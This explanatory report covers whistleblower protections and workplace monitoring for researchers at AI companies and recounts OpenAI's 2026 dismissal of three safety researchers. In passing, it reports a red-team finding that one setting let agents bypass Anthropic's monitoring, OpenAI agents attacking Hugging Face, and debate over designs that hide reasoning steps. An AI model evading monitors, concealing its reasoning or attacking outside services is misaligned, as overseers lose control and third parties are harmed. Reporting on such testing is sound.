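Someone reporting a danger may need to reveal a trade secret, such as what a model's training data contained. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It applies to contractors and consultants as well as employees.

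This immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. A researcher who tells an official that the company may have breached SB 53 probably has it, but one who warns about a danger that breaks no law may not, even if another statute forbids the company to retaliate. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files that the researcher has no permission to see. Classified information has its own rules.

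The researcher can avoid much of this problem by keeping the first conversation with a lawyer general. "My company is about to release something without a test that I think its policy requires" reveals very little. Kodama and Chen recommend seeing a lawyer before making any report, even an internal one, and add that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, former staff and job applicants. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU rules in an area the Directive covers. Conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules can count as a breach, and the Directive also covers breaches that have not happened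 yet but are very likely to.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, people whose employment contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection for such reports since August 2026. The Act's safety duties apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

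A company that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. Public authorities have the same deadlines but may take six months to give feedback in justified cases. People can report to an authority without telling their employer first, and the AI Office has an online tool for reports about AI. If the company then dismisses the person who reported, it must prove that it had another reason.

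The Directive also protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

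Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. The promise covers risks as well as breaches, so on paper it is broader than Article 87. But the code is voluntary, so an employee may find the promise harder to enforce than the Directive.

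### New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers contractors and former employees. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as breaches of law. Before going to a public body, a worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, but not if the danger is imminent and serious. Once the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, employees will be able to report breaches of it under section 740.

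Since January 2025, Illinois's Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers. State laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and Illinois seems to be an exception, though Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only one. A researcher in either state should ask a lawyer whether the state's frontier AI law adds anything to these general rules.

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, so workers rely on its general whistleblowing law, which dates from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law. They can tell their employer, a regulator on a government list or, under stricter conditions, the press. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a suspected breach of a legal duty,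 an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If tribunals apply the same meaning to safety, a worker who believes a release has a one-in-twenty chance of endangering people could be left unprotected.

| Law | Who speaks | What about | To whom | With what belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of law | Agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
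| California, SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI; failure to respond to a danger; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | Reasonable belief |
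| EU Directive and AI Act | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of EU rules, including the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public on conditions | Reasonable grounds |
| New York | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, public bodies | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Employees | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors, company leaders, government agencies | Good-faith belief |
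| United Kingdom | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | The employer or a listed regulator; others on stricter conditions | Reasonable belief, including that the disclosure is in the public interest |

### The ten-day example under three regimes

The result depends heavily on the size of the researcher's company. It is mid-sized, and may never have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. If it hasn't, its safety policy is a private document, and the researcher in California can rely only on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected breach of law. The researcher doesn't know of one, so even the email to the manager may have no protection under the state's whistleblower laws, although most companies ask their staff to raise concerns this way. A lawyer might find a breach that the researcher has missed, for example if the company has told customers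 that it runs the biology test on every model.

At a large frontier developer, the researcher's position would be much stronger. If the published framework requires the test on "significant" models, skipping it may break state law. The researcher then needs only reasonable cause to believe that this model is significant, and doesn't have to settle what the word means. The email should therefore mention the clause as well as the danger, for instance, "I think our published framework requires this test, and I'm worried about what happens if we skip it."

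If Congress passed the federal bill, it would cover the email to the manager at a company of any size, though reporting before the company has had a chance to respond would still be a problem. In the EU, the researcher would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act or other EU rules that the Directive covers. A company that has only trained small models may not have breached the AI Act's safety duties. If the researcher filed an internal report on day three, the company would have seven days to acknowledge it, until day ten, when the teammate plans to publish.

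A report to a **regulator** follows much the same pattern. At a large California developer, any employee could report the suspected breach to a government agency, and a covered employee could also tell the Attorney General about the danger itself. The federal bill would allow a report to an agency or a member of Congress. In the EU, the researcher could use the AI Office's tool on day one. In each case, though, the researcher must find an official who can act before day ten. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

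SB 53 would not explicitly protect a call to a **journalist**, even in an emergency, and Bullock and Arnold conclude that the federal bill would not either. The EU Directive might, because nobody can recall published weights, which seems to fit its reference to irreversible damage. But relying on this exception would carry considerable legal risk, since the researcher would still need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and a court might not accept a one-in-twenty estimate as an imminent or manifest danger.

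### Should the law protect warnings about lawful conduct?

Under section 1102.5, an employee who reports a minor paperwork offence has more protection than one who reports a lawful release that could kill thousands of people. Bullock and Arnold argue that the law should also protect reports of serious dangers, because law often lags far behind new technology. They give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. By the time the courts had ruled on it, newer services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court didn't decide whether those were legal until 2005. An AI model's published weights could spread around the world long before a court decided whether releasing them was legal.

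Such protection also has precedents. Federal employees can report substantial and specific dangers, and railway workers can report hazardous safety conditions.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, and Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. The federal bill addresses this risk by protecting only disclosures to officials and people inside the company. This seems a good solution, since an official who receives a secret in confidence is much less likely than a competitor to use it.

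False and trivial claims are harder to deal with. Someone who expects to lose their job could report a vague danger and then claim that their dismissal was retaliation. Rules that make retaliation easier to prove also make this easier to do. Gitau and colleagues propose going further, with a law that presumes retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. Such rules help opportunists as well as genuine whistleblowers, who rarely have a document showing why they lost their job.

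The reasonable-belief test should exclude most baseless claims, and the words "substantial and specific" should exclude most trivial ones. Bullock and Arnold expect the same words to exclude fears about highly speculative future harms. This could leave the researcher unprotected, since people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe will call almost any warning of one speculative. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries screens out trivial claims more strictly, but few employees can make the calculation it requires.

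Any reasonable test for which reports to protect will let through some honest mistakes, so it matters how much harm those mistakes do. A mistaken report made in confidence to an official may lead to some questions and a few days of work for the company's lawyers. That burden is small compared with the benefit of hearing about a real danger, so the case for protecting these reports seems strong even when the reported conduct is lawful.

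The case for protecting disclosures to the press is weaker, because a company can't get a published secret back. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who goes public with unclassified information in the reasonable belief that there is an imminent and serious danger, even if that person hasn't tried another channel first. If several people could make that judgement, the most worried of them would decide whether to publish, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Requiring a report to a regulator first, with a deadline of a day or two when a release is close, would reduce that risk, but only if the regulator had the expertise to assess the warning and the power to delay the release.

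## Why might a researcher's messages be monitored?

Whistleblower laws restrict retaliation after a disclosure, but they do little to stop a company from reading the disclosure first. A researcher at a company that trains advanced models should assume that security staff can see activity on its email, chat and file systems. Companies monitor these systems mainly because they have good reason to fear theft, and most of the monitoring is unrelated to safety complaints.

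### Why companies watch their own staff

Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A thief can run the copy anywhere, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Model designs are also worth stealing, and an engineer can memorize the important parts. Firewalls do little to stop someone with authorized access, who can undo years of security work by copying one file.

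The researcher in the ten-day example has reason to share the concern about theft. Nobody can recall stolen weights once they are out, as with published ones, and a thief won't run the biology test either.

Insiders have stolen AI secrets before. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, an internal investigator questioned him in December 2023 after an alert about some of the uploads. He said he had wanted evidence of his work. Google first learned after he resigned that he had pitched his company to investors in China.

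In an October 2026 letter to the Pentagon, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, cited a former Google engineer's January 2026 conviction for economic espionage. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Banks argued that an insider could steal a model's weights, reveal how the military uses the model, or insert a hidden backdoor into it. The letter did not identify a new case of espionage at the military's AI suppliers.

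On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI later arrested an OpenAI engineer. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) notes that the criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. The charge is an allegation, and nobody has publicly tied it to a foreign government.

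Some employees want more security. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), a Hungarian news article, reports that OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 that a hacker had broken in. Some employees feared that China or another power was trying to steal the company's technology. The executives concluded that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote his memo about foreign spies after this incident. Executives can also be targets. In November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the board of the chipmaker Nvidia began investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted its chief executive.

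Security staff also can't tell from a log why someone downloaded a file. A spy may download the same file as a researcher gathering evidence about a skipped test. If the company waits until it knows the person's motive, the file may already be abroad.

### What an insider-threat programme contains

An insider-threat programme combines vetting, access limits and monitoring to prevent theft, leaks and sabotage by staff.

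| Part | What it covers | What it may reveal about someone with a safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Identity, work history, conflicts of interest, sometimes foreign ties | Nothing about the concern, though it may affect how security staff see the person |
| Access logs | Who opened which files, systems and rooms, and when | Who knew about the virology papers |
| Review of work accounts and devices | Messages, downloads and stored files | Whom the researcher consulted, and what they said |
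| Leak investigations | Interviews, and comparison of records with what got out | The source of a disclosure, including one the law protects |

Vetting is strictest for people who handle government secrets. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, contractors with access to classified information must report events that indicate an insider threat. Their staff with security clearances must also report foreign travel and contacts (Federal Register, 2020). At AI companies that do classified work, these rules apply to some staff, but not to everyone who trains models.

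### Monitoring at AI companies

AI companies publish little about how they monitor their staff. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reproduces a statement OpenAI made after the arrest, which describes its security programme in general terms as covering threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". Futurism had already reported in 2024 that OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator", whose work would include analysing unusual activity. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, isolated some of its technology from the internet and installed fingerprint scanners at some doors.

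An employee's questions to a workplace AI assistant can become evidence. In the recorder case, the complaint relies on security-camera footage and on the engineer's questions to an AI productivity tool about meeting rooms and their calendars. CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* dates those questions to about a month ending on 16 September. OpenAI also used its own models to help trace the device, and restricted the engineer's access in stages while the FBI investigated.

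Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people would have to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models, and that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Neither measure requires anyone to read employees' email. None of this evidence shows how often security staff at either company read ordinary messages.

### What S. 5601 would require

Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company would need to hold or be seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total to be covered. It would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or to use a model from a company that had.

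The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations. Suppliers would then have to report their policies and security measures on vetting, insider threats, access controls, supply chains, and the theft of model weights or tampering with them. They would include this information in every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected material incidents such as espionage, sabotage or unauthorised access. They would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that posed an acute risk to national security, and the Pentagon would have seven days to inform Congress's armed services committees.

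The bill would require companies to describe their monitoring, but its guidance on reducing insider risk would be voluntary. A supplier that must describe its programme every three months will probably still want an impressive one. It may also report a suspected leak as a security incident before anyone checks whether the law protects the person responsible.

S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks also describes a similar requirement in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished at the start of December. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that an existing law orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI contractors. *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, by OSIbeyond, a company that sells compliance services, lists workforce and insider threats among the risks that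 framework must address.

### What an American employer may read

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids intercepting other people's messages or breaking into stored ones, but it makes exceptions for consent and for the service provider. So a company that runs its own email system and has told staff that it monitors them can usually read what they send on it.

Personal accounts have more protection, even when opened on a work computer. In 2008 a federal court in New York found that a fitness company, Pure Power Boot Camp, had broken the Act by using a saved password to get into a former employee's private email. Courts have disagreed about messages to a lawyer. New Jersey's highest court ruled in *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010) that an employee's emails to her lawyer, sent from a personal account on a company laptop, stayed confidential. A California appeal court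 ruled the other way in *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), where the employee used her work account after the company warned her that it might look at her messages.

A private company has no power to search someone's personal phone by force, so it needs the owner's agreement. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones during a leak investigation. California's Labor Code bars employers from demanding the passwords to personal accounts, but lets them request personal messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. At-will employees may find such a request hard to refuse.

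The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and bars employers from spying on them for doing so. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors. It would probably cover two researchers who complain together that the company punishes staff for raising concerns, but it might not cover a discussion between them about whether a model endangers the public, since that isn't about their own working conditions.

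If a researcher's email to a regulator is a protected disclosure, the company may break the law by retaliating, for example by dismissing the researcher, even if it found the email lawfully.

### Bărbulescu v. Romania

European employers need a better reason to read employees' messages. In the leading case, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. Company rules banned personal use of its computers, and for nine days in July 2007 the company recorded his messages. When he denied having used the account privately, the company confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included exchanges with his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life, and then dismissed him.

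The Romanian courts sided with the company, as did a panel of the European Court of Human Rights in 2016. But in September 2017 the Court's Grand Chamber held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. He knew about the ban, but the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might read the content of his messages. The judges wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

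They told national courts to ask six questions about monitoring:

1. Did the employer clearly tell the employee beforehand that it might monitor messages, and how?
2. How much did it examine, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
3. Did it have a legitimate reason, and was that reason strong enough to justify reading the content?
4. Could it have used a less intrusive method?
5. What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for its stated purpose?
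6. Did the employee have adequate safeguards, especially against the employer reading content without notice?

Employers can still monitor under this test, sometimes in secret. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras that a supermarket had used for ten days after large stock losses. EU data protection law also requires a legal basis for monitoring, and regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as one, because staff can't easily refuse.

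If the researcher worked in Europe, a company that had warned its staff about monitoring could probably search work accounts for a stolen file, but it would struggle to justify reading a month of the researcher's messages if its only reason was that they had asked about a biology test.

### Leo Szilard and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what can happen when the leaders of a secret project also control how people can object to it. From late 1943, censors read mail to and from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, insisted that people learn only what they needed for their own task. He also had agents watch the physicist Niels Bohr and his family, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bohr's Safety*.

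Groves had reason to worry about spies. An Army report from December 1945 recorded 1,500 leaks, 200 acts of sabotage and 100 confirmed cases of espionage over three years, according to The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014). Monitoring sometimes worked. In February 1943, investigators learned that Soviet agents were trying to contact physicists at Berkeley. They put the physicists under surveillance and had them drafted into the military and moved to less sensitive work where possible, according to a US Energy Department history.

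But Groves also spent years watching Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the project. Szilard openly opposed the limits on discussion, and in October 1942 Groves heard that he might quit. Groves drafted a letter in the Secretary of War's name asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war. Restricted Data's *The plot against Leo Szilard* (2015) reproduces the letter. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* credits a hasty telegram from Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago side of the project, with stopping the plan.

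Agents followed Szilard instead. Spartacus Educational's *Leo Szilard* quotes a June 1943 report that records his Jewish background and his fondness for delicatessens. Security officials recommended ending the surveillance that month, but Groves refused, reasoning that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on something vital. He had a point, but by that reasoning no amount of innocent behaviour could clear anyone. Meanwhile, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who moved to Szilard's laboratory in Chicago, was working for Soviet military intelligence.

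By 1945 Germany was beaten, and Szilard wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan without warning. That spring he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to President Truman. Szilard then started a petition, and Groves insisted that it go only through official channels, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

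The first version of Szilard's petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard later softened it to broaden support. On 4 July he sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and asked them to give every member of their groups a chance to sign. The same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard.

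At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it, arguing that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. The objection was fair, since the weapon's existence was the project's greatest secret. At Los Alamos the director, Robert Oppenheimer, talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. Many other workers couldn't have judged it because they didn't know they were building a bomb.

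*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked that the country not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard dated the final version 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Another published copy lists 68 signers, and higher totals include people who signed other versions.

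Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. On 25 July, the Army issued the order to use the bomb. Groves did not forward the petition to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, until August, and Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

Truman never had the chance to weigh the petition, because it had to pass through a man who was investigating its author. He might well have used the bomb anyway, since Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists had already advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

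The Army also kept two lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the list of signers, concludes that officials used these lists for retaliation. This is plausible but not certain, since he infers it from the lists themselves. According to the museum, most signers stopped working in the weapons industry, some because they couldn't get a security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

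### How monitoring affects reporting

Monitoring can expose a reporter even when the reporting channel works as the company promised. An anonymous report about the virology papers must come from someone who knew about them. Suppose 12 of the company's 200 employees opened the list of training data, and only two of those 12 also opened the release plan. Anyone who can read the access logs has two suspects, even if an outside supplier keeps the reporter's name secret.

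The effect on consultation may matter more. Researchers may not message a colleague with a question if they fear that security staff will read it. Consulting colleagues is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and researchers who are too frightened to do it each decide alone. Overly close monitoring could therefore make a badly judged leak more likely.

According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI asked to see three researchers' phones and later dismissed them, and one of the three, Jasmine Wang, worries that employees will be too afraid to speak frankly to auditors. OpenAI replied that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Wang's worry is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that employees have stopped speaking frankly.

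Records can also help the person who speaks up. If the researcher emails the safety team on day three, the company's systems may show when the message arrived and who opened it. A manager would find it hard to claim on day 20 that nobody had warned them. A court can order a company to hand over these records. Much of what historians know about how Szilard was treated comes from the Army's own files, including his petition and the lists of people who signed it.

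### Can one system catch thieves and protect reporters?

Companies can protect model weights without reading many messages. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data and its two-person rule would obstruct a thief, but the company would learn almost nothing from them about who has complained to whom. Such controls seem the best place to start, though they can't stop someone from describing a secret design in conversation.

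The usual way to protect the reports themselves is a channel whose logs management can't read, as OpenAI promises for its Integrity Line. The EU Whistleblower Directive goes further by requiring companies to keep a reporter's identity from everyone except the staff authorised to handle reports, unless the reporter agrees or the law requires disclosure. But a promise about the channel's logs doesn't cover other logs, which in the example above had already narrowed the possible reporters to two people.

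A better design would let security staff keep collecting access logs but require them to get approval before searching those logs to identify someone who reported a concern. The approval would come from someone outside the management line, such as an internal auditor or a board committee, who could also check a record of each search. The company could still investigate a suspected theft within hours. Groves would have approved every search for evidence against Szilard, so the approver can't be anyone who wants the release to go ahead.

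Congress is considering two proposals for government work. Section 306 of the 2027 intelligence bill would require inspectors general to provide security guidance within seven days to a whistleblower who plans to contact the intelligence committees, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. This would help the whistleblower avoid accidentally exposing a secret when speaking to Congress. A House proposal would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, with protected disclosures, though *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls other details vague.

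An AI company could follow the intelligence bill and name someone to tell staff, in confidence, which facts they may take to a regulator and how. Waiting seven days for an answer would be too long in the ten-day example, because a researcher who asked on day three might not hear back until day ten. The company would therefore need to promise an answer within a day whenever a release was close.

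## May a researcher take the concern to an outside evaluator?

A researcher may take the concern to an outside evaluator if the company has approved the contact. Without approval, telling an evaluator about an unreleased model probably breaches a confidentiality agreement, and the laws that protect reports to managers and officials rarely cover reports to non-profits such as METR. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, including two researchers who say their contact with outside safety experts was within the company's rules.

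### What an evaluator can add

Unlike a journalist, an evaluator can often check a technical claim, and can do so without publishing the details. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, plus other unpublished evidence. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance, which gave the public an independent opinion on passages it couldn't read. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence.

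Evaluators can also find flaws that staff have missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it.

In the ten-day example, an evaluator could run the missing biology test, or judge whether results from a sister model make the test unnecessary. Its opinion would be more independent than those of colleagues who have read the same memos. METR focuses on the risk of people losing control of AI, so SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, would be a better choice for a question about viruses.

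The main drawback of telling an outside evaluator is that one more organisation then holds the secret. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents there in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, so they may not want to hear secrets they aren't cleared to know.

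### The dispute over readable reasoning

The OpenAI dismissals followed an argument about how models reason. Since late 2024, many leading models have worked through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, can help people notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability, and both later joined OpenAI. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang, who also later worked on safety there, and leaders from OpenAI and three of its competitors.

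In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

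By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He also says he removed company secrets before sharing it. If his account is right, he raised the concern internally and got permission before going outside, as most advice on escalation recommends.

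Korbak was dealing with Greenblatt on a different matter. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face in July, and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him over OpenAI's internal chat and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

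Greenblatt was campaigning on model design while helping to investigate an incident at OpenAI. Permission to discuss the agents' logs with him wouldn't automatically cover how the next model worked. Conversations could easily drift from one subject to the other, though nobody has shown that they did.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but he also worried publicly about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

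The security team called in several employees and asked three of them, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

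The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a statement from that day in which OpenAI accused the employees of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The article also describes their posts from September. Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. People who suspect retaliation can point to these posts, but Korbak's also suggests that OpenAI still tolerated open criticism three weeks before it dismissed him.

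On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to continue letting its safety researchers talk openly with people outside the company. They also wanted written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, according to the newsletter thezvi.

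OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. In their statement, which Financial Express prints in full, they referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to keep its models monitorable, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

### The two accounts side by side

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds statements from both sides. The table combines them with the accounts in Hindustan Times and Financial Express.

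| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never shared any outside the company |
| Explanation given | It generally keeps individual employment matters private | They got no written account of what they had mishandled |
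| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason for dismissing her |
| Safety concerns | Played no part | Korbak and Balesni believe these were the real reason |

Wang's case differs from the other two. She says OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and her phone mixed those messages in with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive at once and, she says, shared its contents with nobody. OpenAI commented that the access wasn't the problem, but didn't make clear what was.

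OpenAI has also been vague about METR. Its first statement covered work with an outside evaluator, but Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct without linking it to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says the only reason he was given, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Both accounts could be true if the conversations that worried OpenAI were about model designs, but the company hasn't explained.

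Greenblatt denies having given The Information any confidential information and says he never shares it with reporters. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals. An employee could still have told Greenblatt something confidential, which could break company policy even if he never repeated it. Someone evidently spoke to The Information about Astra, but no public evidence connects that person with the three researchers.

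The disappearing messages don't help much either. Many careful people use them, as Korbak points out, and a leak investigator will wonder what they contained. If the conversations were innocent, deleting them also destroyed evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

Nobody outside the company can say whether the three shared anything confidential, or whether OpenAI's policy was as clear as it claims. Even proof of a breach wouldn't establish OpenAI's motive, because we'd also need to know how it treats employees who break the same rules but don't criticise it. Thezvi, though generally suspicious of OpenAI's account, accepts that an employer can have sound legal reasons for keeping such details private. But without those details, the remaining staff don't know which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise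 safety concerns.

A lawsuit could force both sides to produce messages and policies, but none had been reported by early December 2026. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* mentions that the case caught lawmakers' attention but names none of them. The Federal Trade Commission's broad investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic was already in the news the day before the dismissals were reported, so the dismissals are unlikely to have prompted it.

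### Making the contact official

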